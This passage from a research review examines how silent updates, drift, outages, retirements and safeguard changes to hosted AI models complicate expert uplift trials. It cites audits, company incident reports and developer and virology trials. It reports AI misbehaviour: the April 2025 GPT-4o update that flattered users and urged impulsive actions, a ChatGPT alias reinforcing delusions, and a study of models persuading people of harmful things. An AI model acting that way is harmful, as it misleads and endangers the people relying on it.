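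### Clinicians and office workers

Trials with working professionals are often longer and much bigger, but documented model changes are hard to find in them. The nearest case is a trial that changed the software around the model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool used at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. The tool reads a clinician's notes during a visit and gives a green, yellow or red signal. Red means a possible serious error that the clinician must look at before continuing. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic, and the study compared almost 40,000 patient visits. Independent physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated a sample of the records. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer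 treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The default model was GPT-4o throughout, though that name covers several snapshots. Nearly everything else in the tool changed. In the first month, Penda revised the instructions to the model and the thresholds for alerts because clinicians were getting warnings about tests that their clinics could not perform. It also rewrote the code because answers arrived too slowly when many clinicians used the tool at once. Korom and colleagues therefore treated the first month as an induction period and the weeks from 1 March as the main study. About 40% of visits in each arm fell in the induction period, so the revisions did not upset the balance between the arms. The tool's effect was larger after the induction period than during it.

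The revisions may not be the only cause of the improvement, because 1 March was also the day Penda began a campaign to get clinicians to use the tool, with peer coaching and personal feedback on how often they left a red alert unresolved. Penda had started the campaign because, in the first month, clinicians with the tool were resolving only slightly more of these problems than clinicians without it. Setting aside a period for changes gives a cleaner estimate of the finished product's effect, but it doesn't show what caused an improvement when the team changes something else on the same date.

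In the Nairobi trial, AI Consult also ran silently for the control arm, logging the alerts it would have given without showing them to anyone. During the study, the share of visits in the AI arm that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which Korom and colleagues attribute to clinicians learning to avoid mistakes before the tool caught them. More lenient thresholds would also reduce red alerts, but in both arms. The silent alerts therefore let researchers distinguish a change in the tool from a change in the people using it, which would also be useful in a study of biologists.

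*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. The trial followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Access to Copilot reduced the time people spent on email by 1.3 hours a week on average, and by 3.6 hours among those who became regular users because they had access. The paper doesn't mention any updates to Copilot during those 13 months, but there probably were some, since the study covered the product's first year and the researchers describe the tools of that period as less developed.

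Firms joined between September 2023 and April 2024, so Dillon and colleagues compared workers with and without Copilot at the same firm, and adjusted for both the calendar month and the time since the firm had started. Adjusting for the calendar month removes anything that affects all workers alike, such as a busy season. An update to Copilot would mainly affect the workers who had it, so the update's effect would remain in the estimated benefit of Copilot. Dillon and colleagues also report how that benefit changed with time since the start, but the third month of use was around November 2023 at the first firm and around June 2024 at the last. The time saved on email appeared in the first month and then held steady, while the share of workers using Copilot in a given week fell from a peak of 55% to about 37%. Updates may have made little difference, or improvements to Copilot may have made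 up for the decline in use.

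## Outside audits of drift in deployed chatbots

The Copilot trial could not show whether updates to the product had mattered. Researchers outside the AI companies can look for such changes directly by sending a hosted model the same questions on different dates and comparing the answers. They call a change in the answers over time "behavioural drift". These audits need no participants, so they cost far less than a trial.

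### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known audit, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. The researchers sent all four snapshots the same questions through OpenAI's API. They kept the default system prompt and set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to a low 0.1. The revised version of the paper covers eight tasks.

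| Task | Measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number (1,000 questions) | Right answers | 84.0% | 51.1% | +26.6 |
| Counting "happy" numbers, an arithmetic puzzle (500) | Right answers | 83.6% | 35.2% | +17.6 |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Direct answers | 21.0% | 5.0% | +6 |
| Opinion survey (1,506) | Direct answers | 97.6% | 22.1% | +2 |
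| Multi-step questions using Wikipedia | Exact matches | 1.2% | 37.8% | almost −9 |
| Programming problems (50) | Code that passed the tests as delivered | 52% | 10% | −20 |
| US medical licensing exam | Right answers | 86.6% | 82.4% | −0.8 |
| Visual puzzles (467) | Exact matches | about 25% | about 27% | +2 |

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 often changed in opposite directions, and averages could hide many changes in individual answers. GPT-4's accuracy on the medical exam fell by about 4 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the June snapshot corrected some of the March snapshot's mistakes and made new ones. Chen and colleagues also checked how much of the drift could be chance. When they ran the opinion survey twice on the same GPT-3.5 snapshot, 2.8% of the answers differed for March and 7.0% for June, compared with 27% between the two snapshots.

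### Why 2.4% became 51%

The prime-number result first became famous through the original version of the paper, which reported a larger drop in GPT-4's accuracy, from 97.6% to 2.4%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* described this as a complete reversal in apparent accuracy. That test used 500 numbers, all of them prime, so a model would have scored 100% by calling every number prime and zero by calling every number composite.

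In their reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested the same snapshots on 500 composite numbers, which the original test had left out. The March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June one almost always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 had moved in the opposite direction. In most cases, none of the four snapshots checked for divisors. A typical answer listed the primes to try and then gave a conclusion without dividing by any of them.

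The revised paper adds 500 composite numbers, which accounts for the new figures of 84.0% and 51.1%. The June snapshot's old score of 2.4% on 500 primes meant 12 right answers. In the revised results it also got 499 of the 500 composites right, for a total of 511 out of 1,000, about what a model would score by calling every number composite.

The March figure is harder to explain. If the March snapshot still got 488 primes right, 352 of its 840 right answers were for composites, which is 70% of the composites tested. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor found that it called nearly all their composites prime. The results probably differ because the two teams used different numbers. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of the composites in that range can be identified by their last digit, because it is even or a 5. Narayanan and Kapoor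 excluded every number with a factor below 30 to prevent such shortcuts. A model that recognised the last-digit cases and answered "prime" to everything else would score about 84% on the revised test. The drop to 51% is therefore a real change in the answers, but it may not reflect any loss of mathematical ability.

### Capability and behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor objected more broadly that the paper measured behaviour, which many readers mistook for capability. A capability is something a model can do given a suitable prompt, while behaviour is what it does in response to a particular prompt. Models acquire their capabilities mostly in pre-training, which takes months and is too expensive to repeat for an update. Later fine-tuning is cheaper and happens regularly, and it can bring out or suppress a capability. Updates between two snapshots can therefore change a model's behaviour a lot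 while leaving its capabilities much the same.

The programming task illustrates this well. The prompt asked for code only, but the June GPT-4 put formatting marks before and after its code, and the automatic judge rejected the result. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the original paper never checked whether the code itself was correct. The revised paper does. With the extra text removed, the June snapshot solved 35 of the 50 problems and the March one 26, so the fall from 52% to 10% becomes a rise from 52% to 70%. (A difference of nine problems in 50 could still be chance.)

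The original figures are still cited despite the correction. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites the fall from 52% to 10% as drift "without any version change", but the original study compared explicitly different versions, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. That study is good evidence of what can happen when an alias moves to a new snapshot, but it provides no evidence about silent updates to a fixed snapshot.

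Even after these corrections, GPT-4's behaviour changed a lot in three months. It stopped answering most opinion questions and refused more of the sensitive questions. It also stopped showing its reasoning on the prime-number questions, although the prompt asked it to think step by step, and its average answer to them shrank from 638 characters to 4. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this last change.

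Participants work with the answers they get, so a change in the model's behaviour can alter uplift even if the model has lost no capability. Some changes will matter much more than others. A biologist who copies code by hand would hardly notice stray formatting marks, but they could break an automated analysis. A refusal is more serious, and so is a bare "No" in place of reasoning that the biologist could have checked. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about ordinary users, who work out which prompts suit their tasks and then find that those prompts no longer work. A different prompt would work, but that is little help to users until they find it. Participants with more experience of language models will probably find it sooner, so the same update could reduce uplift more for some people than for others.

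### How often hosted models change

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues provide the best estimate of how often deployed models change. For more than four months in 2025, they sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) and recorded the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply. They flagged a change only if these probabilities shifted far outside their usual range. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

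The rate varied widely between providers. Fireworks, which hosts other companies' models, had 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, while OpenAI's own 19 endpoints had none. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A hosting company can still alter how it runs these models, though users might expect them to be the most stable. When the researchers asked about suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, but Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

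If changes arrive independently and at a steady rate, the average rate implies roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one change during a six-month trial using one endpoint. OpenAI's endpoints showed no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years of observation, which is more reassuring but still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 a year, or about a one-in-five chance of at least one change over six months. The method also requires token probabilities, which 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned.

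A later study by an overlapping team, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), used a method that needs only the text of the answers. It checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on 8 of them. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the earlier rate, but the period was short and some of the changes may have had a common cause. A public changelog confirmed one of the eight, in which the host Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

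Aliases change more often than snapshots. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that DeepSeek's alias `deepseek-chat` went through ten documented releases in nineteen months, about one every two months. The paper also examined seven companies that offer both an API and a chatbot. None disclosed which dated snapshot was serving the chatbot at a given time, so outsiders cannot calculate a comparable rate for the chatbots.

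### How large the changes are

The hourly monitoring could pick up changes too small for any user to notice, so the frequency of changes does not show whether they matter. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024 and measured how far the meaning of each answer was from that model's average. For models without internet access, they found abrupt, lasting shifts on three dates. Only one shift had a known cause, the GPT-4o alias moving from its May snapshot to its August one.

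Most of the shifts were mild. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from telling users that an accurate prediction was not possible to apologising for not being able to make one. The shift on 3 September is hard to interpret because it appeared in several Claude and GPT models at once. Something in the researchers' own software seems at least as likely to have caused it as two rival companies updating their models on the same day.

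Other audits found much larger changes. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how ChatGPT models respond to a user drifting into delusional or conspiratorial thinking. Another AI played the user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. In mid-August 2025, the alias `gpt-5-chat-latest` produced roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, as helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. By early October the balance had reversed. The GPT-4o alias behaved about the same on both dates, which makes a flaw in the comparison less likely. However, GPT-5 graded the conversations for this comparison. Human graders, who assessed only the October conversations, also found more helpful behaviour than harmful, but by a factor of about 2.6.

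The same study casts doubt on using an API to monitor what people get in a chat application. Human graders gave GPT-4o an average harmful-behaviour score of 12.7 per turn through the API and 7.4 in the ChatGPT application, although OpenAI offered that API alias specifically so that researchers could evaluate the chat model. A team that monitors the API could therefore misjudge what its participants get in the application.

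Large model changes can also disrupt a study while researchers are still designing it. The Gemini endpoints used for *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), which tests whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things, changed twice during the design work. On some topics, including physical violence, the latest version of Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted persuasion about 50 percentage points less often than earlier versions.

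In all these cases, the model behind the name may have been replaced. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether naming a dated snapshot prevents drift. Facchini asked models how much to invest in a startup, keeping the pitch the same and varying the founder's name and university. One GPT-4.1 snapshot received the same 5,400 requests in September 2025 and again a year later. The extra money it gave to founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. Five weeks after the second test, the figure was 0.38, a much smaller change than the one over the year.

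The nine effects Facchini measured differed significantly between the two years as a group (p = 0.005), but no single effect differed significantly under the strictest test. In 2025, Facchini's software did not save the version name returned with each answer, so the only record of which snapshot was used is the code that sent the requests. Even with that name, Facchini could not have told from the answers whether OpenAI had changed the weights or only the way it served them. The results are still decent evidence that a dated snapshot can drift modestly over a year. Of the other three models from 2025, two had been retired and one had been withdrawn from the service Facchini had used.

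Drift may also occur over periods as short as a trial. Facchini tested five models twice under unchanged names, five weeks apart. Three showed no reliable change, and a fourth showed a change only by the less strict test. For the fifth, Claude Fable 5.1, the advantage of elite founders rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, a difference that passed the strict test. But two runs per model are too few to show how much a model's results normally vary between runs.

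### From changed answers to changed uplift

These audits can detect a change more reliably than they can rule one out. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several drift studies, including those by Chen et al. and Kirgis et al., and notes that none reports the smallest change it could reliably detect. A study that finds no drift may therefore have missed a change too small for its test to detect.

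More fundamentally, none of the audits measured what a person achieved with the answers. Chen and colleagues sent fixed prompts, and Kirgis and colleagues held conversations with a simulated user. Real participants rephrase their questions, check the answers elsewhere and ignore advice they distrust. If a model began refusing a question that biologists could settle with a two-minute web search, an audit might show a large change while uplift hardly moved. Conversely, an error in one early step could ruin a week of laboratory work but barely affect an average over thousands of prompts. An audit can establish that the treatment changed during a trial, and sometimes on which day, but there is no way to convert a 33-point fall on prime numbers, or a drop of 0.1 standard deviations in a bias, into a change in uplift.

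## What company notices and incident reports reveal

An outside audit can show that a model's answers changed, but seldom why, which the companies that run the models do know. After some incidents, they have published dates, causes and the share of requests affected. They also publish model retirement dates, and in 2026 Anthropic explained in some detail how it had changed the biology safeguards on one of its models.

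### An update that OpenAI reversed within a week

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company could see by Sunday that something was wrong, changed the system prompt late that night to soften the effect, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back before paying users, according to a message from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

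Someone who used ChatGPT every day that week would have had the old version, the new one, the new one with different instructions, and then the old one again, all under the name GPT-4o. In a 26-week trial, those five days would carry a weight of less than 3%, so even if the update had cut the time saving from 30% to 15%, the pooled estimate would have fallen by less than half a percentage point. Individual participants could lose much more time. A biologist who asked on the Saturday whether a flawed experimental plan was sound, and got praise for it, might have spent the next month carrying it out.

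OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It published a full explanation on 2 May, eight days after the rollout began. In it, OpenAI said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. At that rate, a six-month study would span two or three of them. OpenAI also tests new versions on a small number of users before release, so a few participants could be using an unreleased version.

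OpenAI did not detect the model's sycophancy in testing. Its automated evaluations looked good, and users in the small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates to the models in ChatGPT.

### Faults in serving Claude

In August and early September 2025, errors in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. According to *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report on Anthropic's status page, one bug degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September, with more affected from 29 August. Another affected some Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 requests from 26 August to 5 September, and Anthropic later added Opus 3 to the list of affected models. Willison's *Anthropic status*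 (2025) notes an earlier fault that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. The symptoms included odd characters and broken code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

The longest-running bug sent requests to the wrong servers. It initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues*. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. Even a small share of requests can involve a large share of users. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of being affected, someone who sent 100 requests would have a 55% chance of getting at least one degraded answer.

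Anthropic published the dates on 9 September, five weeks after the first bug appeared, and a technical account on 17 September. If researchers interviewed a participant in mid-August about a strange answer from Sonnet 4, neither they nor the participant could have known that there was a fault.

The first bug overlapped with the last 18 days of the wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues, which ended on 22 August and whose AI arm could use Sonnet 4. Those days covered roughly the last 14 of the trial's 39 sessions. The effect on the results was almost certainly negligible. Claude models produced 26% of the AI arm's tokens over the whole trial, and even if all of those had come from Sonnet 4, the bug would have reached only about one request in 500. It may have reached none, because the trial's models ran without the usual safety classifiers and Anthropic may have served them separately. But if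 the trial had started two weeks later, the bug would have been at its worst during the trial's last week.

Answers can also get worse when the model and the servers are working normally. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code, its programming agent, including one to how hard the model reasoned. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so users reported very different symptoms. The weights and the API were unaffected, and Anthropic had resolved all three problems by 20 April. If a trial had given computational biologists Claude Code that spring, the treatment would have been unevenly degraded for several weeks, but the logged model IDs would not have changed.

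In all these cases, the company explained the problem only after users complained, so incident reports are a poor guide to how often such problems happen. ChatGPT had about 500 million users in April 2025, and a change in its tone caused an uproar within days. If answers about viral proteins became slightly worse, the few thousand people able to notice might never complain enough to prompt an investigation. The outside audits described above found changes that no company had announced, so the published incidents undercount the changes. The reports also don't measure any effect on people's work. Anthropic counted degraded requests and OpenAI described a change in manner, but neither reported whether anyone took longer over a task or got it wrong.

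### Retirements and notice periods

OpenAI's early Codex models, which wrote computer code, had one of the shortest notice periods on record. OpenAI's list of past retirements dates the announcement to 20 March 2023 and the shutdown to 23 March. The list needs some care as a historical source. One of the four models, `code-davinci-002`, is also listed for shutdown on 4 January 2024, so either some access survived or one of the entries is wrong. OpenAI has also edited the notice since the shutdown. It now recommends GPT-4o as the replacement, a model released more than a year after Codex closed.

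Chat applications tend to give less warning than APIs. Around the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI unexpectedly removed older models from ChatGPT, then restored access after this caused confusion, according to a brief account by the website LPCentre. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice before finally removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, though enterprise customers kept limited access until April. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, OpenAI argued that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so this could still be several hundred thousand people, and would have included anyone whose study protocol specified GPT-4o.

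| Model | Where | Announced | Withdrawn or due | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | API | 20 March 2023 | 23 March 2023 | 3 days |
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT, most users | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| `chatgpt-4o-latest` | API | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | API | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 61 days |
| GPT-5 and o3 | API | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 days |
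| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |

OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its API on 14 July 2025, in the third week of the wet-lab trial. Participants may have kept access to the model through ChatGPT, or lost it without Hong and colleagues recording the loss.

OpenAI currently promises six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, but it has not always given that much. GPT-5 and o3 got six months, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got only three, though they do not look like the specialised variants to which the shorter period applies. The much smaller GPT-4.1 nano had received six months. A user on the OpenAI Developer Community forum complained that the January shutdown was coming "without required notice". OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter notice in its list.

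Anthropic's *Model deprecations* commits the company to at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Every such notice it issued in 2026 gave between 60 and 62 days, about a third of a six-month study. Anthropic also publishes a tentative earliest retirement date for each current model, which for the Fable models is exactly a year after release. These dates are more useful to researchers than a notice period because they can be checked before anyone is enrolled. The company acknowledges that retirements deprive researchers of models they need for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again at some point.

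Google and Amazon set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host and manage. Two laboratories in the same trial could therefore lose the same model on different days if one accessed it through Anthropic and the other through Google.

### Fable 5 and its biology safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Initially, Claude Opus 4.8 took over when a safeguard intervened. At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that average included the many users who never ask about biology. Biologists were affected much more often, because Anthropic had arranged for Opus 4.8 to answer most requests about biology or chemistry. Anthropic later described this as launching with "almost all biology queries blocked". It had chosen broad safeguards so that people in other fields could have the model weeks or months sooner.

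Anthropic suspended all access to Fable 5 three days after launch. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that on 12 June the US government applied export controls requiring the company to keep foreign nationals from using the model, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Neither a notice period nor the promise not to retire the model before June 2027 would have helped a researcher. Access returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier, which flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. This affects biologists too, since many of them write code to analyse their data.

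The main change for biology came on 7 August. Anthropic had rewritten the rules for what the biology classifier should block, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% across its products, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The model was still called Fable 5, but it now answered many questions that would have gone to another model the day before. Most of these were everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and some were clinical. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model.

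Anthropic later described the 85% figure in *Made with Fable 5.1* as the reduction for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Trained biologists make relatively few such requests. Suppose the original classifier blocked every biology question, and the new one lets through 85% of elementary questions but no research questions. The share blocked would fall from 100% to 23.5% for someone whose biology questions are 90% elementary, but only to 83% for a researcher whose questions are 20% elementary. These proportions are invented, but they show how a large change for the public could be a small one for participants in a study of experts.

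Constantin (2026), in *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, a news report on the change, mentions that before August some users' harmless requests triggered the safeguards and some sessions stopped partway through a task. Such interruptions could slow a participant down even when the weaker model's answer was good.

The August announcement also mentions in passing that Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the model answering the blocked biology questions. It gives no date for the switch, which can't have come before Opus 5 was released. The release was probably on 24 July, since Anthropic lists 24 July 2027 as the model's earliest retirement date. For a virologist, this switch was arguably the most important change of the summer, because it replaced the model that wrote nearly all of the answers. Cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8, so a biologist who also wrote software might have received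 answers from three models under one name.

A biologist switched from Fable to Opus 5 may have lost little in August but considerably more after Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Opus 5 had not changed, but the new Fable model scored much higher than the old one. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's tests gave Opus 5 29.0%, Fable 5 24.7% and Fable 5.1 52.6%. The difference between Opus 5 and Fable 5 is within the margin of error. Anthropic ran both Fable models with their safeguards on, so Opus 5 did some of their biology tasks, which probably lowered their scores. The tests did not observe biologists at work, so they don't directly measure how much the switch affected them.

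### June to November 2026, from a participant's side

Suppose a study of biologists ran from 1 June to 30 November 2026, and a participant used Claude's chat application, always chose the most capable model on offer, and had a subscription that covered it. The table shows which model would have answered each of two kinds of question.

| Dates in 2026 | Model chosen | Elementary biology question | Virology research question |
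|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 June | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| 9–12 June | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8, almost always | Opus 4.8 |
| 12–30 June | Opus 4.8 (Fable 5 suspended) | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| 1 July to late July or early August | Fable 5, new cybersecurity classifier | Opus 4.8, almost always | Opus 4.8 |
| Late July or early August to 6 August | Fable 5, new fallback model | Opus 5, almost always | Opus 5 |
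| 7–31 August | Fable 5, narrower biology classifier | Usually Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
| 1 September to 8 November | Fable 5.1 | Usually Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
| 9–30 November | Fable 5.2 | Usually Fable 5.2 | Probably an Opus model |

The participant would have gone through eight periods but seven different configurations, since the suspension in June brought back the configuration from the study's first week. (If Anthropic changed the fallback model on the same day as the biology classifier, there were seven periods and six configurations.) The longest stretch without an announced change to the chosen model was 69 of the study's 183 days, on Fable 5.1. These counts include only changes Anthropic made public. It may also have revised the system prompt or tried intermediate versions of the classifier during the weeks of retraining.

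According to the two right-hand columns, a participant who asked elementary questions would have received answers mainly from five models: Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. A virologist would have had Opus 4.8 until late July or early August, then Opus 5 until at least 8 November. If the researchers compared the virologist's results before and after each Fable release, they would look for an effect on 9 June and 1 September, when the virologist's model had not changed, and would have no reason to check the date when it did.

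Participants would not all have changed models on these dates. Most subscription plans included Fable 5 only until 7 July, and only for up to half of a user's weekly allowance. After that, users had to buy usage credits to keep using it, and some would presumably have gone back to an Opus model. Anthropic set Fable 5.1 to reason at medium effort by default in the chat application and at high effort in Claude Code. Anthropic had also begun enrolling vetted scientists in its Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers them Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with safeguards designed for professional research. A virologist admitted to the programme in October would have gone from Opus 5 to the full abilities of Mythos 5.1, while colleagues in the same treatment arm stayed on Opus 5.

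A study that requested `claude-fable-5` through the API would have avoided Fable 5.1 and 5.2. It would still have lost access to the model for most of June, and the August change to the classifier would probably have affected it too. An older model would have been no safer. A team that chose Claude Opus 4.1 on 1 June would have received notice of the model's retirement four days later and lost access on 5 August, with almost four months of the study left.

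## Repeated measurements of expert uplift

The most direct way to measure how a model change affects people's work is to repeat an uplift study with newer AI and compare the results. METR has done this with experienced software developers, and Anthropic with PhD-level biologists. Both series suggest that AI became more useful to experts between early 2025 and 2026, but neither gives a reliable estimate of the increase.

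### METR's first trial with software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. The 16 participants had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. The tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

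Because the researchers randomised tasks instead of people, developers could work both with and without AI throughout the trial. A new model released in April would have changed the treatment, but the comparison would still have been valid. On tasks that allowed AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or its successor, 3.7 Sonnet.

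Becker and colleagues define the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so a negative figure means that AI saved time. They used the developers' forecasts to adjust for how hard each task was, which makes the estimate more precise. The result was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%, so AI made these developers slower. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%.

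The researchers looked for explanations in screen recordings, interviews and surveys. They considered 20 possible factors and found evidence that five contributed to the slowdown. Many of these factors were specific to this setting, and the researchers warned that later models might well speed up the same developers.

### The second trial

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with the same basic design. METR (2026) reports data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some smaller and newer.

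| Trial | Developers | Pay per hour | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The first row covers all 16 original developers, and the second only the ten who agreed to come back for a third of the pay, so the 37-percentage-point difference between the rows does not measure how much AI improved the same people's speed within a year. Both intervals from the second trial also include zero. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but it bases this on conversations with participants and calls the trial data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

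The main reason is that some developers and tasks were missing. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI.

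The pay cut gave developers less reason to accept the restriction. METR believes higher expectations of AI explain most of the refusals, but expectations and pay both changed between the two trials, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

The outcome had also become harder to measure. During 2025 more developers adopted agents, AI programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. A developer could start an agent on one task and work on another while waiting, and some found it hard to say how long either task had taken. AI looks slower when the waiting time is counted than when it is left out. Some developers also said that their finished code differed in quality or documentation between the two conditions, in which case the recorded times are not for equal work.

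### Why rising AI use damages a repeat

Random assignment can't correct for the missing tasks, because it happens after developers decide what to submit. The bias can make the measured saving fall while the true saving rises. Suppose that all of a developer's tasks would take equally long by hand, and that AI cuts the time for half of them by 10% and for the other half by 50%. The true average saving is 30%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks in the second group, the trial measures a saving of 23%. A year later, AI cuts the time for tasks in the second group by 70%, so the true average saving is 40%. But the developer now hates doing those tasks by hand and withholds nine in ten of them, so the trial measures a saving of only 15%.

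This distortion comes from the AI that developers use in their work outside the study, so it arises even when everyone follows the rules and no one in the control arm secretly uses AI.

The argument assumes that developers know which tasks AI would speed up. There is some reason to doubt this, since participants in the first trial misjudged even the direction of the average effect. An independent reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, uses forecasts developers made before METR assigned the tasks. AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where the developer expected it to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest, so the forecasts seem somewhat informative. However, TFD gives no confidence intervals, and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference.

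TFD also tried to estimate how much the missing data could matter. Across the whole sample, AI saved 6%. If half of the tasks and developers are missing, and the missing ones resemble those in the sample that gained most, the saving rises to about 20%. TFD deliberately uses assumptions that favour a large effect and does not present the 20% figure as a best guess.

METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound. That is reasonable given the missing tasks and developers, but the problems with recording time and comparing quality could bias the result in either direction.

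METR is considering several other designs. In one, researchers would set the tasks, so developers couldn't withhold the ones they least want to do without AI. In another, each developer would work either with AI on every task or without it on every task. This would also reduce the selective withholding of tasks, but METR expects it to put off even more developers. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more developers to accept working without AI.

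### Anthropic's virology trials

Trials with biologists usually set everyone the same task, so participants can't withhold tasks that suit AI. The longest public series of such expert trials is in Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports it publishes with its models. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed Anthropic as the only one of seven AI companies to have reported a human uplift trial. OpenAI had published one with 50 PhD-level biologists in January 2024, but it tested GPT-4, a much older model.

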